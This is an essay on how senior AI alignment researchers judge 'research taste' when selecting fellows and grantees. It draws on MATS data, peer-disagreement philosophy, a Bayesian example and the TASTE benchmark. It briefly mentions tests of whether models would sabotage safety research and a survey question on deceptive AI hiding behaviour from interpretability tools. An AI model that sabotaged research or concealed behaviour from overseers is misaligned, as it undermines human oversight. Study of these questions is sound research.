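# Viewpoint bias when senior researchers judge research taste in AI alignment

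## What research taste means in AI alignment and who judges it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with aims or habits that nobody chose and that are hard to detect. Some alignment research consists of experiments on current systems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no case of sabotage. Other research is mathematical or philosophical, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today.

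Research taste is good judgment about which problems, methods and experiments are worth pursuing, and about how to interpret the results. Grants, jobs, fellowship places and mentorships in AI alignment are scarce, and the evaluators whose ratings decide who gets them look for research taste. These evaluators disagree about how hard alignment is and which approaches could work, so they may mistake agreement with their own views for good judgment.

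### What researchers mean by taste

LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish a good deal of informal work, defines research taste on its *Research Taste* page as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. That definition is too vague to use for selecting people. The Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months of supervised work, and its staff have had to be more specific.

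In their review of the winter 2023–24 round, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues name depth, breadth and taste as three criteria. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organisations and agendas (programmes of research with a stated route to making AI safer) and knowledge of useful results from other subfields. Taste is judgment about direction and strategy. It covers which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, and when to stop or change course. Rocket and colleagues also include balancing risks under taste, such as the risk that safety research speeds up AI capabilities.

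Balancing risks differs from the other skills because no measurement available now can settle disagreements about it. Researchers who disagree over a badly measured result can measure it again. But whether a finding would help capability developers too much to be worth pursuing depends on how fast one expects AI to advance and how near one thinks the danger is.

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and has mentored about fifty junior researchers. His 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, separates day-to-day coding and execution from a set of conceptual skills that are harder to learn, which he calls taste. These include choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that could settle a hypothesis, thinking of rival explanations for a result, and knowing when the evidence is strong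 enough. He thinks these skills take a long time to gain, because the feedback is poor, but very little time to use. A supervisor is therefore valuable even in a weekly meeting of an hour and a half, where Nanda says he can "lend you my research taste". The speed with which taste can be used may also explain why senior people feel able to judge it quickly in others.

### What the evaluator gets to see

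A grantmaker may have little information about an applicant at first. When Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025, applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The call covered 21 research areas, and Coefficient Giving advises newcomers to start with its reasons for selecting them. This helps applicants learn what the funder wants before they spend weeks on a proposal, but it also means that the funder has partly chosen the problems before they start writing.

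Employers usually see more, including a CV, references, an interview and often a work test. Many also look for "mission alignment", the field's term for a commitment to reducing the risks of AI. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, thinks plenty of operations jobs don't require much of it, but leadership posts and roles with a lot of independence benefit greatly from it. That is reasonable, because people who work without close supervision pick their own problems. But interviewers can only infer commitment from what candidates have done and how they talk about AI risk, so a deeply committed candidate with unusual views of the risk may seem less committed than a lukewarm one with the usual views.

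Fellowships leave the best records of how research taste is judged. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Mentors chose their own scholars because the organisers considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% between mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the following round, describes interviews that usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The programme has since grown to 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page, and its staff now do part of the assessment centrally. For winter 2027, MATS gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Those who pass apply to "streams", in which one or more mentors share a research agenda, and the mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with.

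Of the people who judge research taste, mentors see the most of a candidate's work. Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He describes this first assessment of their potential as very noisy, even with so long a task. He takes about 32 of them into a five-week online phase and about eight into a twelve-week residency, largely based on a two-week research sprint. By then he has watched people do actual research. He warns applicants at the outset that he is open to any work that shows strong research skill but will be more excited by work that matches his interests, which he lists. A supervisor has good reason to prefer projects he can supervise well, but this gives an applicant who picks a topic he likes a better chance than one with equal judgment who doesn't.

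### Why results rarely correct a rating

A rating of taste is a forecast about future research, so somebody could in principle check it, but in practice the check comes late or never. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah explains in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. Olah is describing people who carry out their own ideas. A grantmaker who reads 300 words about somebody else's idea learns even less from how it turns out.

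Alignment adds its own delay to judging whether research was worthwhile. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the dangers of future systems, with no ground truth to check the forecasts against. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note that many tasks in managing AI risk lack practical empirical feedback loops. A project can produce a well-cited paper and turn out years later to have been irrelevant.

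Rejected applicants supply almost no evidence about whether their ratings were right. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one, since mentor time is its limiting constraint. Under that policy, many of the mistakes will involve people who do their research elsewhere or leave the field, and nobody traces the outcome back to the rating. Successful applicants don't fill the gap, because the money, colleagues and supervision they receive also affect how well they do. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) makes this criticism of MATS, which surveys its alumni but has no comparison group, and so may be crediting its training with results that come from picking strong people.

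The main earlier signs are the evaluations that mentors give their fellows. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of the programme's own applicant data, found that application materials explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in those evaluations in three successive cohorts. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores move together, with a single factor accounting for 60% to 69% of the variance in four cohorts of roughly a hundred fellows or fewer. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression on one count lifts the scores on the others. The scores alone cannot rule out that able fellows may really be good at all four things. Either way, the scores are of little use for separating a mentor's opinion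 of a fellow's research from the mentor's opinion of the fellow's commitment.

### A mentor's score in place of a result

To get feedback faster, Olah suggests that learners write down a list of research ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss the ideas on which the two still disagree after reflection. Olah calls the mentor's opinion a proxy, meaning an observable sign used in place of something that can't be observed directly. It is worse feedback than carrying out the idea, but the learner can get vastly more of it.

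The discussion is very important here because the scores alone would measure only how far the learner's opinions are from the mentor's, not why they differ. Suppose the learner gives an idea a 9 and the mentor gives it a 3. The mentor may know of two groups that tried it and failed, which would be useful for the learner to know. Or the mentor may believe that the whole line of research rests on a wrong picture of how AI will develop, in which case the 3 mostly reflects the mentor's school of thought.

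Another of Olah's exercises addresses this by asking learners to consider where their own community's taste has been wrong and to state the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view, because their taste is very likely to follow that of their collaborators and advisers. Olah also reprints a reply from the researcher Christian Szegedy, who traces most of his own mistakes to listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah finds a lot of truth in this but cautions against survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to write in about it.

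Selection tends to keep the number and drop the conversation. An applicant whose idea earns a 3 gets a rejection email.

Formal tests of taste also use experienced researchers' preferences as a stand-in for taste. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well AI models judge safety research proposals. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the right answer for each pair is the one an experienced researcher confidently preferred, although such researchers often disagree with one another. In its summer 2026 round, MATS tested the taste of 393 applicants by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their results with the mentors' choices. Of the applicants who got the top grade, 47% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 12% of those whose work fell below expectations. The scores had almost no correlation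 (0.03) with the programme's composite measure of research, technical and soft skills, so the test evidently captured something the composite missed. It is harder to tell whether this was taste, because the test results were compared only with mentors' preferences.

One question in the same round came closer to testing opinions. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the highest-scoring fifth and 3.8% of those in the lowest. Most of that gap opened before mentors saw the applications. A high score is some evidence that a person has read and thought about the subject, but it also means that the person agrees with the reference ordering.

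### Where competent researchers part ways

Viewpoint bias matters more in alignment because competent people disagree about the field and individuals change their minds. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and towards work that it can test on today's models. In his 2025 call for applicants, Nanda says he is now fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering. A few years earlier, the same newcomer with the same excellent plan for it would probably have excited him more.

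Institutions know about these disagreements, and some hedge against them. MATS spread its winter 2023–24 mentors across ten agendas as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", in case some proved unviable. Coefficient Giving says in its call for work on AI governance that its staff disagree with each other on many points.

A small 2026 survey gives a rough measure of how much opinions differ. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 researchers to privately rate 14 statements about alignment on an 11-point scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then added one statement, opened the poll to the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, and collected 1,444 votes.

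The panel was most divided over the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The average answer was +1.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same spread as if answers were distributed evenly over all eleven points. The public respondents leaned the other way, averaging −1.2. They were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1.

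Another statement, which concerns both methods and the difficulty of the problem, was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Among the public respondents, 84% agreed, but the panel averaged only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One respondent thought reasonable precautions would prevent the problem, while another expected an evolutionary arms race. If those two people sat on a committee reviewing a proposal for a new interpretability tool, they would probably disagree about its promise, however well the applicant had designed it.

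The survey does not represent the field, and CaML does not claim that it does. CaML chose controversial questions close to its own concerns. Its panel probably cares more about s-risks and non-human welfare than most alignment researchers do, and several members work on animal ethics or animal advocacy rather than technical alignment. Respondents interpreted words such as "neglected" differently, and a zero could mean either a considered middle position or no opinion. With only 14 respondents, inviting a few different people could have changed any of the averages. Still, the respondents follow the subject closely, and they disagreed widely on questions that determine which projects look worth doing.

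A research agenda usually reflects a worldview, meaning a set of beliefs about how hard alignment is, how AI will develop and which kinds of evidence count. Evaluators have worldviews too, and they are as prone as anyone to homophily, the tendency to associate with or favour people similar to oneself. Shared beliefs can produce homophily, as can a shared background. MATS, which selects about 4–7% of its applicants, advises them to show clear mission alignment, know the main models of AI risk and connect with the alignment community. This advice is sensible, and people who follow it will know more about the field, but they will also come to resemble the people who assess them. When a senior researcher then rates one of them highly for taste, it is hard to tell how much of the rating reflects that person's judgment and how much reflects agreement between the two.

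## When agreement is evidence of good judgment and when it is bias

Agreement can be a fair reason for a higher rating when the evaluator has good grounds for her view, because she may reasonably think that an applicant who reached the same view got something right. Viewpoint bias means rating a person or project higher for sharing the evaluator's worldview than the evidence for that worldview justifies. By this definition, an evaluator who was certain about a question despite thin evidence rewarded agreement too much, even if events later prove her right. Someone whose worldview turns out to be false may still have rated everyone fairly on the evidence available at the time.

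Evaluators can have this bias without any ill will. It may feel to them like they are just noticing that one applicant understands the problem and another doesn't.

### Other reasons for the same low score

Suppose an evaluator thinks that safety depends on understanding what happens inside neural networks, and she gives a low score to an applicant who wants to test models only by their behaviour. This could be viewpoint bias, or it could be favouritism, since she may be saving the place for a former student. The two are easy to confuse because people who have worked together for years tend to think alike. But a favourite would keep his advantage even if he changed his mind about neural networks. With demographic or prestige bias, the same proposal would score higher if it came from a different sort of person or a more famous university. An evaluator who dislikes novelty would mark down even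 an unfamiliar method for looking inside networks, and wouldn't object to behavioural testing, because it isn't new.

An organisation may also turn the applicant down because their interests don't match its work. A laboratory hiring for its interpretability team can reject a good researcher who wants to work on something else, just as a hospital looking for a cardiologist can reject an excellent dermatologist. A mentor such as Nanda may also prefer work that matches his interests. It becomes a problem when poor fit is treated as poor ability, for example when the interviewer gives the rejected applicant a low mark for research taste or tells a colleague elsewhere that the applicant has poor judgment. A funder that claims to support the whole field can't justify rejecting people for poor fit as easily as a team with one project can.

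### Why evaluators are at risk

The argument for expecting viewpoint bias in alignment has six steps:

1. The outcomes of alignment research come late, or nobody can observe them.
2. Evaluators therefore rely on their own sense of what matters.
3. That sense depends on their worldview.
4. Competent researchers hold different worldviews.
5. So ratings of research taste partly track agreement with the evaluator.
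6. So evaluators underrate competent people who disagree with them.

Every step of this argument is open to objection. First, some outcomes are known within months, such as whether an experiment replicates, whether a tool works on a new model and whether other groups want to use it. These results are mostly evidence of execution, meaning how well someone carries out research on a given question, and they don't show whether the question was worth asking.

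Evaluators can go beyond their instincts by reading references and earlier papers and watching a candidate reason. Someone who thinks of a rival explanation for his own result has shown skill, whatever the evaluator thinks of his agenda. Such evidence is probably the best reply to the whole argument, and the reply gets stronger the more work the evaluator sees. A grantmaker with only a 300-word expression of interest has to judge mainly by the choice of topic. References help less than one might hope, because referees' worldviews can bias them too.

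Much of research taste has little to do with worldview. Designing an experiment that could settle a hypothesis takes the same skill whether the researcher is optimistic or pessimistic about alignment. Worldview matters most in judging the choice of problem, because the evaluator must estimate how much a solution would help, and that depends on how she expects AI to develop. A single score for taste combines problem choice with skills that depend much less on worldview.

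Dissenters in alignment are harder to dismiss as incompetent than believers in astrology, whom astronomers needn't treat as equals in a dispute. Some alignment researchers now disagree with their own earlier views. Members of Nanda's team changed course, for example, and it would be odd to say that they were incompetent before they did.

Some evaluators surely try to correct for this bias, and a few may overcorrect by favouring someone with interesting but unorthodox views. But the bias is hard to correct when it affects how carefully they read. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments against their prior beliefs, did more to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker than arguments that fitted those beliefs. An evaluator who reads this way would think her low mark was deserved, because she did look harder and find more flaws.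 Edwards and Smith studied how people evaluate arguments in general, but other researchers have run experiments on whether peer reviewers favour conclusions they agree with.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that evaluators underrate dissenters because their ratings track agreement. If an evaluator is probably right, people who disagree with her are, on average, somewhat less likely to have good judgment, so a lower rating for them is correct. She is biased only if she lowers their rating more than their disagreement justifies.

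### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that half of all candidates have good research judgment, and that a disputed question has two possible answers. Good candidates reach the right answer 70% of the time and the others 50%. The evaluator is 90% sure of her own answer. The probability that a good candidate agrees with her is 0.66, which is the sum of the probability that both are right (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) and the probability that both are wrong (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). For the other candidates, the probability of agreement is 0.50.

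Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a candidate who agrees with her is good:

(0.5 × 0.66) / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 57%

For a candidate who disagrees, 0.34 replaces 0.66 and the result is about 40%. The evaluator started at 50%, so agreement raises her estimate by about seven points and disagreement lowers it by about ten. If she were only 60% sure of her view, agreement would take her estimate to about 52% and disagreement to about 48%. If she were 50% sure of her view, she would learn nothing about the candidate from his answer.

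In general, let p be the share of good candidates, c the evaluator's confidence in her own view, q the chance that a good candidate is right, and r the chance that one of the others is right. Then

P(good, given agreement) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

where A = cq + (1 − c)(1 − q) and B = cr + (1 − c)(1 − r).

For disagreement, 1 − A and 1 − B replace A and B. The difference between A and B is (2c − 1)(q − r), so even an evaluator who is right to be confident learns little from agreement on a question that good judgment barely helps people answer. The table varies the 70% and keeps the other candidates at 50%. Each cell gives the chance that a candidate is good, first after agreement and then after disagreement.

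| Evaluator's confidence | Good candidates right 60% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 60% | 51% / 49% | 52% / 48% | 54% / 46% |
| 90% | 54% / 46% | 57% / 40% | 62% / 26% |
| 100% | 55% / 44% | 58% / 38% | 64% / 17% |

The 60% column may be the realistic one for questions about how AI will look in twenty years, since even able people have had little feedback on such forecasts.

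Viewpoint bias can be measured as the penalty for dissent beyond what the evidence justifies. Suppose the evidence supports 60% confidence but the evaluator feels 90% sure. In the 70% column, she lowers a dissenter's chance of being good from 50% to 40%, when the correct figure is 48%. An evaluator with the right level of confidence will still underrate a dissenter who happens to be good, just as she would a good candidate who interviews badly, but she will be right about dissenters as a group.

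Even a fair two-point difference can have a large effect on who is selected. If a programme takes one applicant in twenty and many have similar applications, a small advantage for those who agree with the assessors could give them most of the places.

The example also assumes that candidates form their views independently. Suppose instead that weaker candidates repeat the majority view in the field and the evaluator holds that view too, so that 80% of weaker candidates agree with her. Good candidates still agree 66% of the time. Agreement now lowers the chance that a candidate is good to 45%, and disagreement raises it to 63%.

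Evaluators can also go wrong by double counting. If a candidate agrees with the 90%-sure evaluator on three unrelated questions, the evaluator can combine the evidence and reach 70%, or 24% if the candidate disagrees on all three. But opinions about alignment tend to be related. Someone who expects AI systems to become skilled deceivers will probably also doubt behavioural tests and want tighter limits on deployment, for the same reason. Answers that follow from one belief should count roughly as one answer, which leaves the evaluator near 57% if the candidate agrees and 40% if not.

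### How sure she may be when her equals disagree

Whether agreement is evidence of good judgment therefore depends largely on how confident the evaluator should be when equally experienced researchers hold the opposite view. Philosophers have debated for about two decades how to respond when an equal disagrees.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should give an equal's conclusion the same weight as your own. He imagines two friends, equally good judges of horse races, who watch the same finish. One is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. If the first friend stayed 70% confident of being right, she would have gained some evidence that she is the better judge. After many such disagreements she would be almost certain of it, without having checked any results. Elga calls this absurd. Evaluators of alignment research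 also seldom learn which side of a disagreement was right. A senior researcher who has concluded over ten years that the other side has poor taste may have no evidence for this except having disagreed with it many times.

On the equal weight view, an evaluator with one equally qualified opponent should be 50% confident in her own view, and at that level a candidate's agreement is no evidence of good judgment. But philosophers define equals, or "epistemic peers", differently. For Kelly (2006), peers match in general virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and have had the same exposure to the evidence and arguments. For Elga, you count someone as a peer if, setting aside your own reasoning on the question, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. Two alignment researchers with similar abilities and the same reading are peers in Kelly's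 sense, but each might not count the other as a peer in Elga's.

Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer about abortion. Elga accepts that the people we count as peers on controversial matters tend to share our views. He considers the objection that this means listening only to one's own side, and replies that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind. He adds that few people agree with their own camp about everything, so the equal weight view requires far more deference than most of us show.

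This may satisfy a fair-minded evaluator, but it gives a partisan one an excuse to discount her opponents by relying on the worldview they dispute. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a principle called Independence, which is meant to prevent this. Under this principle, when you assess the credentials of someone else's opinion, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on the disputed matter. So an evaluator who thinks interpretability will fail can't use that view to conclude that a candidate who thinks it will succeed has poor judgment. She needs grounds that don't presuppose her answer, such as his record on questions that have since been settled.

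Elga thinks that if Ann set aside everything she and Beth dispute, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Christensen isn't sure, because Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Researchers who disagree about alignment agendas usually have more in common than Ann and Beth do. They read the same papers, run similar experiments and often believe that advanced AI could be dangerous. Elga says the equal weight view does call for suspending judgment when a disagreement is less deep.

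Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He argues that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and your peers' opinions of it. If the evidence strongly favours your view and you have read it correctly, a peer's dissent should lower your confidence, but not all the way to 50%. A well-informed evaluator can therefore keep some of her confidence when a peer disagrees, though less where the original evidence is thin, as it is for many claims about future AI systems, because there the opinions of peers can outweigh it.

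Kelly also warns against simply counting how many people agree. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those who trained at Harvard mostly didn't. When students believe something because their teacher does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. By the same reasoning, an evaluator shouldn't feel much surer about interpretability because twenty of her former fellows agree with her.

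Philosophers have not settled the matter. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some peers reject the equal weight view, so by its own standard its believers should lower their confidence in it. An evaluator doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree, because Elga, Christensen and Kelly all require her to have a better reason for discounting her opponents' view than that her own view is hers. On questions where thoughtful people who have read the same work disagree, a confidence of about 60% is easier to defend than 90%.

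### Disagreements that do reveal bad reasoning

Evaluators may reply that they are marking down bad reasoning, not its conclusion, and sometimes they are right. Kelly discusses a case in which two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One says $43 and the other says $450, which is more than the whole table spent, so nobody has to give the two answers equal weight.

A disagreement can also expose a less obvious mistake. Suppose a paper reports 99% accuracy for a detector of deceptive answers. The evaluator is impressed until she notices that 99% of the answers in the test set were honest, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored just as well. A candidate who builds his whole plan on that paper has probably missed this problem. She is using her own reasoning about the disputed question to judge him, which Independence appears to forbid, but the disagreement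 is still good evidence about his judgment. She can also show him the error, and he can check it without sharing her worldview.

Repeated disagreement may be informative too. Christensen compares people to almanacs, of which 99% are right 98% of the time and the remaining 1% are right only 1% of the time. In the example, you have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, your confidence in that entry should fall sharply, to about 60% if every entry is either true or false and the errors are independent. If the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on 17 entries chosen at random, it is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you can trust yours again.

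This works because the entries are mostly independent and you had outside evidence that your own almanac was reliable. A candidate who rejects 17 claims that all depend on AI progressing quickly has, in effect, rejected one claim. And an evaluator whose confidence in her judgment comes only from her opinions about alignment has no outside evidence that it is reliable.

A general impression that someone argues badly is harder to interpret. Kelly describes two members of a seminar who begin by respecting each other. Over the term, one comes to find the other's arguments flimsy and his replies to objections weak, and stops regarding him as a peer. This is reasonable if the arguments really are weak, but not if dogmatism prevents her from seeing their merits, and Kelly concedes that the two situations may seem the same to her. An outsider would also have trouble telling them apart, because people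 with good evidence for a view and people attached to it for other reasons both tend to find the opposing arguments unconvincing.

### The swap test

An evaluator can ask herself whether she would give the same rating to an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried a similar exercise in *Considering the opposite*. They proposed that several biases in social judgment come from failing to consider possibilities at odds with one's present beliefs, so people led to consider the opposite should show less bias. They applied this idea in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

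To use the swap test, the evaluator first writes down her objection to an application, for instance that its main assumption rests on two experiments with small models. She then imagines a proposal for her own favourite agenda that rests on equally weak evidence. If she would have called that proposal promising, she is objecting to the application's conclusion. Her score for the quality of the reasoning should stay the same after the swap. Her forecast of how useful the project will be may change a little, but only as far as her confidence in her own worldview is justified.

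A weakness is that she has to use the same judgment that is in doubt to decide what counts as equally good. Writing down concrete flaws helps, because it is easier to see that two proposals both lack a control group than to compare how insightful they are.

Suppose a candidate denies that there is an alignment problem because, he says, AI systems only ever do what programmers write into them. This is a factual mistake about how developers build modern AI. It deserves a low mark whichever view it is used to support, so an applicant who feared AI on equally mistaken grounds should get one too.

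Now suppose he knows the literature. He argues that training on human writing gives models roughly human values, that companies lose customers when their products misbehave, and that most published examples of misbehaviour come from contrived tests. He also says which experimental result would change his mind. Many alignment researchers would admire the taste of someone who argued just as carefully that those tests understate the danger, so they should admire his too. A safety team might still decline to hire him to work on a problem he doesn't believe in, but it should record that as the reason. A funder might want to pay for the experiment, since people on both sides could learn from it.

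Christensen considers a far more extreme dissenter, a man in a foil hat who thinks most people are deluded and cites Elvis as his authority. The man disputes so much that he and an evaluator share almost no beliefs she could use to assess him. Christensen suggests that you should revise your belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed and as likely to reason correctly as you are. Merely lacking independent proof that he is worse in these respects isn't enough reason to revise it. An evaluator has no good independent reason to defer to the man in the foil hat, but she has several in the case of the well-read sceptic, whose code works and who can fairly summarise the papers he disagrees with.

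Evaluators should also run the swap on applicants they agree with, though they are less inclined to. A candidate might write that interpretability is essential because nobody should trust a system that nobody understands. An evaluator who works on interpretability may well accept this without question. If he had written that interpretability is hopeless because neural networks are too complicated to understand, she would have asked for evidence.

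The swap is least helpful when the evaluator considers a proposal dangerous, perhaps because it would speed up the development of more capable systems. She shouldn't necessarily make the same decision about an equally careful proposal that she considers safe, since the two would have different consequences if she is right. If the possible harm is large enough, she may refuse the dangerous one even when she is only 60% confident that it is dangerous. The risk is a reason to withhold the money, but it needn't count against the applicant's ability. However, an evaluator who treats weighing such risks as part of taste, as MATS has done, could easily record a disagreement about danger as a lack of judgment.

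## How much experienced reviewers agree on which research is good

When experienced researchers working alone compared pairs of AI safety proposals, they agreed on the better one 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. This most direct test of agreement in AI safety comes from TASTE, a set of paired proposals that Baig and colleagues built to test AI models. They had to measure how often experienced people agree before they could mark a model's answers. If researchers nearly always preferred the same proposals, whatever they thought about alignment, applicants would have little to fear from any one evaluator's worldview.

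### How TASTE measured agreement

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that could have prompted these proposals, added some questions of their own, and had the model write new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions, each with three proposals of a little under 300 words.

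Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the results. Four of them independently read each set of three proposals and scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

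Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by checking whether two researchers preferred the same proposal out of two, ignoring ties. They compared each researcher only with the two people in the opposing pair, who had a separate conversation, because discussion partners may agree as a result of one persuading the other.

Research on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, shows how much this precaution matters. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement among NIH-style reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so discussion had led each panel to a consensus that other panels didn't share. Pier (2017) examined the conversations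 in such meetings as a possible cause of unreliable reviews.

In TASTE, discussion didn't raise agreement with the opposing pair overall:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Only the strong-confidence ratings made after discussion were clearly better than chance, and they made up only 58 of the 285 comparisons at that stage. Even if those 58 were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 points either way, so the rise from 59% could easily be luck. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which Baig and colleagues take as a sign that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't.

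For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored at least two points apart, and they used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. In 74 of them, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no researcher in an opposing pair had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one opposing researcher's score at random for each proposal and compared the two scores. This probably understates agreement slightly, because people use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% among the pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

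### What the percentages are worth

Agreement of 53% sounds like pure guesswork, but it needn't be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that every researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

which equals 0.53 when a is about 0.62. On these assumptions, one researcher's preference is worth a little more than a coin flip, and a majority vote of nine would find the better proposal about three times in four. But the calculation fails if the researchers make correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several of them make for the same reason. People who share a false assumption can agree every time and be wrong every time.

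The 77% agreement rate comes from pairs that somebody found easy to judge, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers would agree on an ordinary batch of applications. It also depends on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied the official answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and another for 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement falls to about 70%.

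The judges spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal, and sometimes judged work outside their own speciality. They might have agreed more if they had had a day for each proposal and a chance to look up earlier work. However, ten minutes may be close to what a grantmaker spends on a 300-word expression of interest.

The proposals were also fairly similar in quality. The researchers gave 72% of them a 2 or a 3, and only 20 of their 1,071 scores were a 5. Even excellent judges will disagree about how to rank proposals that are nearly equally good. The researchers would have agreed more if the batch had included some brilliant and some hopeless ideas.

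In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also generated 40 proposals with AI and entered the two they liked best in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. They didn't tell the selectors who had written the proposals, and nobody noticed that it was an AI. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of cases the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreading by one researcher accounted for 17%, ignorance of relevant earlier work for 9%, confusing text for 6%, and uncertainty over how well a proposal answered its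 question for 5%. The rest fitted none of these categories.

So at least a third of the disagreements came from problems that slower reading, clearer writing or better knowledge of the literature might have fixed. Worldview could explain many of the differences in expectations and priorities, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a researcher may doubt a technique because she tried it last month and it failed. In one recorded case, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces because it was a simple first step, while her partner thought it was unoriginal. They kept their preferences after talking, and the arguments they gave didn't depend on how hard either of them thought alignment was.

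An AI model created the categories and did the sorting, so the percentages are rough. TASTE was also unlikely to capture the field's deepest disagreements, because all the proposals were for empirical projects and all the judges did empirical work. The judges also all came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre in the same community. Somebody who thinks we can learn almost nothing about superhuman models from experiments on current ones would have disagreed with the whole panel.

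MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans with mentors' evaluations of the same fellows. The correlations in three successive cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The plan scores didn't predict later publications either. But a good researcher can write a poor plan, and MATS suggests that reviewers may have been scoring qualities such as how much a project would reduce AI risk, while mentors cared about execution.

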